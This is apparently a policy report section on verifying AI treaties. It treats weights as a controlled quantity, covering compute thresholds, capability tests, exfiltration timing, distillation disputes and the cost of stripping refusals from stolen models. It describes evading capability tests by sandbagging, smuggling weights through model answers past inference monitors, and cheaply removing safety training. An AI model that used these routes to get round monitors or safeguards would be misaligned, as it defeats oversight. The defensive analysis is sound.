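### A model above a training-compute threshold

A threshold for training compute would cover models that nobody has listed. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval for runs from 10²² FLOP upwards, and limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. They describe these numbers as best guesses.

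Other proposals differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists suggested treaty thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ for reporting. The highest of these numbers is 100,000 times the lowest, whereas the two sides in the dispute over the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium differed by a factor of eight.

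Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and inspectors can check the estimate against the chips. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues use this measure to control training, and it suits that purpose well. An agreement could also control copies by defining a significant quantity as one copy of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

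Inspectors cannot determine a model's training compute from its file. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters on every fragment needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on one trillion fragments and 6 × 10²⁵ to train on ten trillion. Both versions take up one terabyte. To tell them apart, inspectors need the training records, which a state with a secret model would not provide.

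The threshold would also cover models that are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download it. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from using such models, and try only to prevent large modifications. A rule that counted each copy as a significant quantity would be violated from its first day.

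Their limit on modifications still allows a lot of further training. In the running example, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train the model on about 17 billion more tokens. A run below 10²² FLOP would not need to be reported, and it could still cover about 1.7 billion tokens, or the text of some 12,000 long books. A developer could specialise the model considerably with that much text.

Distillation can also stay below the reporting level. Training the 10-billion-parameter student on 100 billion fragments takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write those fragments, at roughly two operations per parameter for each fragment, but the draft would not count this because it counts only computation that changes a model's weights. Above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give inspectors access to all the training data, and the inspectors might recognise another model's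 output in it. They would not see this student's data, because its training falls below that level. Such a small student might lose much of the teacher's ability, but inspectors could not tell from its training compute whether it had.

The threshold permits more capable models each year as developers learn to train more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to their upper threshold and, for comparison, to the IAEA's figure for plutonium.

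| Years from now | Compute for the same ability | Plutonium, if it followed the same trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 kg |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2.7 kg |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.9 kg |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.3 kg |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.1 kg |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.03 kg |

In a little over four years, a developer could match a model at today's upper threshold with a training run too small to report. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training. They would also let the head of the agreement's technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

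Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year, and some researchers in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would review them every couple of months. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same significant quantities since 1977. Frequent changes are manageable for a rule on future training but awkward for a rule on copies. Suppose a company legally publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold falls to 3 × 10²³ the following year. Every copy would then violate the rule, and nobody could recall them.

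### A model above a tested capability level

The third candidate is a model that performs above an agreed level on tests of dangerous abilities, such as planning cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. This is closest to what governments care about. In principle it covers an efficient new model, a fine-tuned copy and a distilled student, whatever their size or history.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it exists. This is a strong objection to a capability limit on training, but it matters less for a rule about copies, because the model already exists and inspectors can test it.

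*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the science of evaluating models as immature. Small changes in how testers word their questions can change a test's results considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a model as safe.

Test results can also be hard to interpret. According to the same review, the researcher Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide much better evidence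 than a quiz, but it would be slow. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, would instead require developers to show that their models are safe.

A state that wants to avoid controls has an incentive to make its model do badly on tests. It could train the model to give poor answers to questions that look like tests, or give inspectors a weaker version. Inspectors could use fingerprints to check whether the tested file was the one in use, but not whether the model had performed as well as it could. Performance also depends on the instructions, software tools and computing time the model gets for each answer. A file could therefore fall below the limit one year and above it the next without changing.

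Testing can put the model at risk. IAEA inspectors can send a laboratory samples of nuclear material too small to make a bomb, but testers need the whole model to run it. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body request saved versions of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, including the final version. Unless the tests took place on site, each request would create another copy to guard. Their draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility, which would reduce this risk.

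The most workable rule would probably combine the three units. Training compute would determine which models inspectors must test, and the test results would determine which models go on the list. The significant quantity would then be one complete, usable copy of a listed model, or of a recognisable descendant, outside the permitted sites. The rule could still miss secret models and small distilled ones, but inspectors would not have to measure a model's danger each time they found a suspicious file.

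### Pathogens and the limits of counting vials

Rules for dangerous pathogens already cover material that multiplies. In the United States, the Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold certain microbes and toxins, and its list included more than 80 of them in 2009. The rules required each laboratory to keep an accurate inventory, which in practice could mean counting vials.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that relying on counts of vials gave a false sense of security. Someone could take an undetectably small amount from a vial and grow a large volume from it within hours or a day, leaving the number of vials unchanged. The council recommended that laboratories stop measuring quantities of microbes, except when sending them to another site, and instead record which agents they have, where they keep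 them, who has access and when, and what the agents are for.

The council did not extend this advice to toxins because they cannot reproduce, so the requirement to record their amounts stayed in place. An AI agreement could make the same distinction by counting chips and controlling access to weights.

Access records provide weaker evidence than a material balance because they show who could have made a copy, but not whether anyone did. The council noted that even a careful observer might miss the theft of a tiny amount, and that a US defence advisory board had found both video monitoring and rules requiring two people in the laboratory ineffective as then practised. Computers have an advantage because they can record every access to a file automatically. But a state that copies its own model could alter the records, so inspectors would need equipment that the state could not tamper with.

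The council also wanted to divide the list by risk, and to add or remove agents without long delays. A new vaccine, for example, could make a pathogen less useful as a weapon and justify looser controls. The public release of a model with the same abilities as a listed one could also justify looser controls on the listed model. Many pathogens also occur in nature, which limits what guarding laboratory stocks can achieve. Openly available models likewise limit the value of guarding closed ones.

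The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets no fixed quantity. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe that would be illegal in a weapons factory. If the same test were applied to AI, a company could run thousands of copies of a model for its customers, while a single copy at a secret military site could be a violation.

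A purpose test is useful for deciding whether a copy is legal once someone has found it, but less useful for planning inspections, because purpose is hard to observe and the same weights can help a chemistry student or a weapons designer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which uses a purpose test, has no inspectorate, and negotiations on a system to verify it collapsed in 2001. A list of permitted sites would be easier to check, since inspectors could treat any copy elsewhere as unjustified unless its holder showed otherwise.

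### Why a leaked model cannot be replaced like a key

Cryptographic keys are even more like weights than pathogens are. A key is a secret number used to unlock encrypted data or prove someone's identity. A thief can copy it without removing the original, so security engineers do not try to detect theft by counting keys. Key management guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to replace a key if they suspect that someone else has it, and to give each key a limited lifetime so that a stolen key eventually loses most of its value even if nobody notices the theft.

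An AI agreement could borrow the idea of acting on suspicion. If inspectors found an unexplained gap in the access records, they could demand new passwords, new encryption keys and closer monitoring without first proving that a copy exists.

These steps would protect the weights only against future thefts. A stolen key that proves identity becomes useless when the systems it opens stop accepting it, but a thief can run stolen weights on its own chips. The owner can keep stolen weights unreadable only if the thief has just an encrypted file and the owner destroys every copy of the decryption key before the thief obtains one. Once the thief has a usable copy, the owner can train a better model and withdraw the old one, but the stolen copy will work as well as before.

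## How long it takes to move a model out

A stolen copy of a model keeps working, but the thief first has to get it out of the building. The volume of data is the closest thing a model has to a physical quantity, because a network connection can carry only a limited number of bytes a day and a meter can count them.

### Size, traffic and time

If a thief sends the weights out along with a data centre's normal traffic, the transfer time is

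T = S / (B × f).

S is the size of the weights, B is the amount of data that leaves each day, and f is the share of that data the thief can use without setting off an alarm. For the one-terabyte model, S is 1,000 GB. If 1,000 GB leave the data centre each day and the thief can use all of it, the transfer takes one day. If the thief can use only 0.5%, or 5 GB a day, it takes 200 days.

A value of 1,000 GB a day is modest for a large service. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 chips running a large language model at full speed handles about 1.4 MB of text a second, or 120 GB a day. At that rate, about 600 chips would produce 1,000 GB a day, and 10,000 chips about 17,000 GB. Real traffic is often lower, because chips are rarely all busy, but images and video would add to it.

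| Data leaving per day | T if f = 1 | T if f = 0.05 | T if f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 10 days | 200 days | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 20 days | 200 days |
| 17,000 GB | 1.4 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The size of the file is also uncertain, because research in 2026 found that model weights can be shrunk much further than had been assumed. T falls in proportion to S, so a file half the size would take 100 days instead of 200, and a file a tenth of the size would take 20. Anyone who sets a limit on outgoing data should therefore base it on the smallest usable version of the model.

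### Checking the model's answers

The best evidence on f comes from a defensive study, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The study assumes that an attacker controls the servers that run a model and tries to smuggle the weights out inside the model's ordinary answers. It examines how much the attacker could send before a check on those answers detected the theft.

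A language model chooses each fragment of text, or token, partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. Given the same question and seed, the same model should make almost the same choices. The system therefore records every question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server checks a random sample of the answers to see whether the genuine model would have produced them. An answer with a hidden message would contain tokens that the model was unlikely to choose.

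The match is imperfect because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2% of tokens. Checking an answer takes much less computation than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished answer in a single pass.

The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and let each answer run to 500 tokens. For each token, they counted the alternatives the check would have accepted, which sets a ceiling on the hidden information an answer could carry. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5%. That gives the f of 0.005 used above and makes a leak at least 200 times slower.

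An attacker can still send data faster, but then risks discovery. Detecting the leak resembles the IAEA's sampling problem, but the inspectors' odds are much better because leaking a terabyte through a chatbot requires altering a huge number of answers. At 2 KB per message, 1,000 GB of daily traffic is 500 million messages. If the attacker has altered 1% of them, a random sample of just over 0.02% would contain about 1,000 altered messages. In the plutonium store, the state needed to empty only four cans, so inspectors had to check 44% of all the cans for a 90% chance of detection.

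False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions. At two bytes per token, 1,000 GB is 500 billion tokens. If the trusted server checked 1% of them, the higher rate would produce 50 million false alarms a day and the lower one 500,000. Nobody could investigate each one, so a security team would have to look for patterns across users or machines. Rinberg and colleagues leave the owner to decide which patterns should count.

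The running example has over 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the tests, so its ceiling could differ. The researchers also leave open how far an attacker could raise the ceiling by choosing unusual prompts.

The result assumes that the checking server is honest, that the records are complete and protected against tampering, and that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check. It also assumes that all data leaves through the channel the system records, so the method does nothing against someone who walks out with a storage drive. The researchers say the method cannot protect a model by itself.

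Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of leak:

- **Fast:** the leak ends before anyone can step in. For example, an attacker who controls 10,000 servers might have each one send a ten-thousandth of the file.
- **Intermediate:** the leak takes days or weeks, so a security team has a chance to stop it.
- **Slow:** the leak takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost most of its value because newer ones have caught up.

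Checking the answers slows a leak that would otherwise take one day at 1,000 GB a day, but at 17,000 GB a day the leak still takes only 12 days with the check. B also includes the traffic of every other site that holds the model, since a thief could collect parts of the file from several sites.

### Security levels and limits on outgoing data

Owners can also reduce B with an egress limit, a cap on the data that can leave a facility each day. How strict the limit needs to be depends on the attacker. The usual scale for rating attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation.

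| Security level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

Rinberg and colleagues mainly want to help companies move from SL3 to SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what SL5, the top level, would require. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

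The draft would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved code. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, to keep the weights inside even if other defences failed. The limit would depend on the size of the model and the expected threat. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted storage devices, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

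An owner can find a suitable limit by rearranging the formula to B = S / (T × f). If the owner of the one-terabyte model wants any leak to take at least a year, the limit is 2.7 GB a day without checks on the answers (f = 1). With checks that reduce f to 0.005, the limit rises to 548 GB a day, roughly the text output of 330 busy chips. That may be enough for a company's own researchers, but a public chatbot with millions of users would need far more. The SL5 network is likewise meant for development, training and internal use.

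Egress limits are already in use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic included them in security measures it described in 2025. They study a different limit, which caps traffic between groups of chips inside a data centre so that the chips can run models but not train large ones. In their tests on two machines, a cap of 1 MB a second kept training from finishing in a reasonable time. Even at that rate, 86 GB can pass in a day and the whole one-terabyte file in under 12 days, so a cap that prevents training may be too loose to protect weights.

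### Sudden theft, slow leaks and distillation

The IAEA's distinction between abrupt and protracted diversion applies fairly well to files. A thief could copy the whole model to a drive at once or leak it at 5 GB a day over 200 days.

Stealing a model slowly is riskier than stealing plutonium slowly. A state that has taken 4 kg of plutonium can wait years and add another 4 kg from elsewhere, but a thief with half of a weights file probably has nothing that works. If the owner removes the model from its servers after 100 days, the thief may never get the rest.

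Inspectors could use this to build a rough substitute for the material balance. Each day they would add B × f, the most that could have leaked unnoticed, to a running total that started when the model was installed. Once the total reached S, they could no longer rule out that a complete copy had left. This is close to the reasoning behind a significant quantity. In the running example, this would take 200 days, after which the owner could retire the model or accept looser controls on it. The total would have to cover every site, and it would not include anything that left by another route.

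Distillation is one such route. The customer receives only genuine answers, which the service is meant to provide. No part of the weights file leaves, so checks like those of Rinberg and colleagues would not detect it.

The amount of data can also be small. The student model described earlier, with 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of its teacher's text, which is 200 GB at two bytes per token. If the customer collected that text over 200 days, it would average 1 GB a day, or 0.1% of the traffic of a service that sends 1,000 GB a day.

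| Route | Data that leaves | Time needed | Would checking the answers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file on a drive | 1,000 GB | Minutes to hours | No |
| Slow leak through answers | 1,000 GB | 200 days or more at 1,000 GB a day | Probably, if the thief went any faster |
| Distillation | 200 GB in this example | As fast as the service will answer | No, because the answers are genuine |

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

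In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

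Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It puts DeepSeek's collection of training data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The spokesperson said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance (Associated Press, 2026).

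The two governments had already discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials there said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

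Other American assessments are more cautious than the official's. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April, Kyle Chan said that distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs, which have published real innovations. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Just Security, called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for that progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

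The volume of data cannot settle this argument. Billions of tokens are a small part of the trillions a developer trains on, but the later stages, which teach a model to reason or use software tools, need much less data, and good examples from a stronger model could make a large difference to them. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American answers. Only the developers could easily do that, and the Chinese companies have little reason to publish a result that might support the accusations.

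### Whether a number of queries could be a threshold

An agreement could try to define a significant quantity of queries, above which a company would count as having extracted a model. The known cases give little idea of where to set it, because the largest reported figure is about 3,200 times the smallest. In a 2024 project described by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. According to the national security publication Lawfare, Google reported an attack with 100,000 queries, and Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

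The numbers differ partly because the goals differ. A few thousand well-chosen answers may add a skill to a model that is already capable, but they cannot reproduce all of the teacher's abilities. At 2,000 tokens each, the Shanghai project's 5,000 answers would take up about 20 MB, or one fifty-thousandth of the one-terabyte file. A threshold low enough to cover that project would also cover many ordinary business customers.

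A limit for each account would not help much either. Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a regular user could reach in a few months. To count the accounts together, the company would first have to discover that thousands of them belonged to the same customer, and by then it would have better evidence than the count. A limit on the total number of queries would restrict honest customers just as much.

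The American agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns instead, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, or subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want AI companies to compare their data, because a distillation campaign can spread its requests over several providers. A query count could be one of these warning signs, and a company could set a lower threshold for its most sensitive models. But a query count would be a poor legal definition of a lost model, because the same number of answers can transfer very different amounts of ability.

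### When the state owns the data centre

All these measures depend on an owner who wants to keep the model in. A state that wants a secret copy of its own model could connect another cable, switch off the meter or send an employee out with a drive, instead of leaking the model through a chatbot. At 1 GB a second, copying the one-terabyte file to a drive takes about 17 minutes. The state could also distil the model inside the building, without opening any customer accounts.

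An egress limit therefore binds such a state only if inspectors control the limit. The system that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for traffic between chips shows how difficult this would be. The owner runs the data centre and installs monitoring software supplied by the inspectors, who choose the threshold and check the reports. The owner must show that the software covers every connection and that nobody has altered the measurements. In the weakest version the inspectors take the owner's word for this, while in a stronger one security chips provide cryptographic evidence.

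That evidence could show that a known meter was working properly, but not that the building had no other connection. Inspectors would have to trace the cables themselves, seal the equipment that enforces the limit and search for storage devices at every exit. The SL5 draft allows encrypted drives, but a state that owns the data centre would also hold the keys. Inspectors would therefore have to record each drive and confirm that it arrived at an approved site, and even then they could not be sure that nobody had copied it on the way.

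Checking the model's answers would also be difficult, because the trusted server needs its own copy of the weights and a government would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors take one away. The server would have to stay in the data centre, and both sides would have to be able to examine it before they sealed it. The inspectors would also need to choose which answers to check without the owner's knowledge.

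The IAEA leaves transport out of its conversion times. Inspectors who cannot control every route out of a state's data centre should do the same for AI and assume that the transfer time is close to zero.

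## From possession to use: the conversion time of copied weights

With the transfer time at zero, the remaining delay is the time needed to turn a file into something harmful. The IAEA's conversion time ends with finished metal parts. For a model, a comparable end point is a copy that runs on the holder's chips, follows harmful instructions, and has whatever extra training and software the task needs. The attack comes afterwards and needs a separate estimate, because a cyberattack might take a day and a biological attack many months.

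If the holder works through the steps in order, then

time to use = finding the code + loading the model + removing refusals + adapting the model + building tools.

Any step the holder completes before obtaining the weights adds nothing to the conversion time. The IAEA likewise assumes that everything except the nuclear material is ready in advance.

### Getting the copy to run

A file of weights is unusable without a program that matches the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the calculations that connect them. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only this architecture and enough chips to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more employees need to know it.

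The file also reveals much of the architecture. A commenter in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that it lists every block of numbers with its size and probably a useful name. Banerjee, who describes the post *Why Steal Model Weights?* as hastily written, agrees there that weights reveal the architecture but thinks they reveal little else about how the developer built the model. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's other secrets.

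Some details may be missing from the file, such as the exact formula the model applies to numbers as they pass from one layer to the next. An engineer can test a guess, because a wrong formula makes the model predict text badly. Recovering the missing details might take days for a design close to published ones and months for a design with several unpublished ideas, but both figures are guesses. To preserve this delay, an agreement would have to protect the code as well as the weights. A later RAND report defines five security levels for such algorithmic insights and identifies 44 ways attackers could obtain them.

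Loading the model is quick for anyone with the chips. Reading the one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, the same as copying it to a drive, and reading from five drives in parallel cuts that to just over three minutes. A thief who compressed the file to smuggle it out would also have to decompress it, and perhaps retrain the model a little to restore its quality.

Someone without the chips has to wait much longer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, which publishes such models and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is reasonable for small criminal groups, but it offers little reassurance about a state with its own data centres.

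Developers could try to lengthen this step by tying a model to particular secure chips, so that a copy would not run on others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this hardware locking. They doubt it would help outside a few niche uses, partly because it needs highly specialised hardware.

### Removing refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who holds the weights can often undo this with a little further training, and experiments have shown for years that doing so is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model for less than $200 of computing.

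Newer models have not proved much more resistant to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against tampering. They tried nine types of attack on each model, searching 40 settings for each attack, and excluded attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the models complied. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Size gave no protection in smaller trials, where a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

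The limit on lost knowledge matters because careless retraining can ruin a model. When the researchers maximised harmful answers without that limit, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A thief therefore needs time for trial and error. A prepared state could do most of this in advance on an open model of similar design. The IAEA makes a similar assumption about bomb-makers, that they have already practised with dummy parts.

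Removing refusals also matters more for stronger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters before and after their safeguards are removed. It multiplies the share of dangerous requests each model answers by the model's score on a test of related knowledge. Removing the safeguards raised this product more in larger models, which have more knowledge to apply once they stop refusing.

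Few specialists expect a model's refusals to survive deliberate changes to its weights. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, judges that people can probably remove the guardrails from all open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls these safeguards relatively easy to remove and makes it a priority to test models under deliberate retraining. Tse and colleagues note that the person who alters a model can pass the altered copy to many others, so the safeguards need to be removed only once.

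Sometimes this step takes no time. OpenAI's researchers have used a "helpful-only" version of their o3 model, which lacks the usual refusals, for safety tests. A thief might take such a version, and a state could copy its own version.

### Whether training can make a model resist

Developers have tried to build models that are harder to retrain. Progress is easiest to measure in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that defenders often say models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that independent testers have broken the best of these defences within several hundred steps. They add that even several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

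Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data looked more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents that might teach skills relevant to biological weapons, about 8% of all documents in the strictest version. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

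The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did badly on most tests of that knowledge, but they could use a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. A different defence made it harder for models to use such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage needs the model less, which makes this weakness less serious.

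A newer study questions even the resistance to retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rescaled some of the weights in a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The rescaling is cheap and does not change the model's answers, but it does change how fast the model learns. They then trained three versions on biology questions for 293 steps:

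| Model | Score on the training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance was simply an artefact of how the developers had written down the model. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions but only about 60% of it on new ones. With three runs of each version, the remaining six points could be chance. The test was also much shorter than the original, which ran for 10,000 steps. Still, an inspector should not add weeks to a conversion time because a developer filtered the data.

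Filtering would not suit every danger. Casper and colleagues find that it works best when developers can remove a whole scientific field, and they leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which allows a rough estimate for a larger model. The running example has 145 times as many parameters. If it uses all of them on every token and chip time grows in proportion to parameter count, the same retraining takes about 4,900 chip-hours. That would take about ten hours on 500 chips and cost about $20,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour.

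Removing ordinary refusals should take far less computation. With 500 steps of the same size, it would take an estimated 250 chip-hours, or about two and a half hours on 100 chips, and cost about $1,000. A thief who needed 40 attempts would spend about four days and $40,000. Even the full 10,000 steps would stay well below the reporting level in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues.

### Adapting the model and giving it tools

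A model that no longer refuses may still be bad at the task. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025, it studied how much a determined attacker could improve the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of chip time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker using OpenAI's own training methods.

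The researchers cut refusals to almost zero without reducing the model's general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more and got better at searching the web. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the retrained versions did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

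Training the model to hack achieved very little. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches rarely helped. In simulated networks, the model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly blamed general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on good ideas too soon.

Later models have fewer of these weaknesses before anyone retrains them. In July 2026, the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Its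 safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The two best closed models in earlier tests had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

The low success rate matters less because a copy can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 60% per attempt, three attempts are enough to reach that level. But ten trials give only a rough estimate of the true rate, and the simulation had no active defenders, whereas each failure on a real network could alert them. The simulation also contained a deliberate route to the target and gave the model its initial access.

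Adapting a capable model for hacking may already take almost no time. If a holder wants extensive training, the OpenAI study gives an idea of how long it would take. At $4 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 250,000 chip-hours, or just over ten days on 1,000 chips, and $10 million buys about 100 days. More chips would shorten this, though such training does not always divide evenly among them.

The tools are ordinary software that lets a model search the web, run programs and keep track of a long task. An experienced team could have them ready before it gets the weights, but a new team might need days or weeks. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic tools and acknowledge that better ones could have raised their scores.

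### A conversion-time table for models

The table below gives the time and cost of each step for the one-terabyte model, assuming the holder has a complete copy. A prepared holder also has the code, chips and tools.

| Step | Prepared holder | Unprepared holder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the code | None (assumed) | Days to months (judgement) | Mostly engineers' pay (judgement) |
| Loading the model | 3–17 minutes (calculated) | Weeks or months to obtain chips (judgement) | Depends on the hardware |
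| Removing refusals | None to 3 hours (scaled up from measurements) | About 4 days with 40 attempts (scaled up from measurements) | Up to $40,000 (calculated) |
| Adapting the model | None for a capable model (judgement) | 10–100 days (calculated from OpenAI's assumed budget) | Up to about $10 million (OpenAI's assumption) |
| Building tools | None (assumed) | Days to weeks (judgement) | Mostly engineers' pay (judgement) |

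Like nuclear material, copied models come in forms that need different amounts of work:

| Starting form | Main work remaining | Time to use if everything else is ready | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with code, without refusals | Load | Less than an hour | Calculation |
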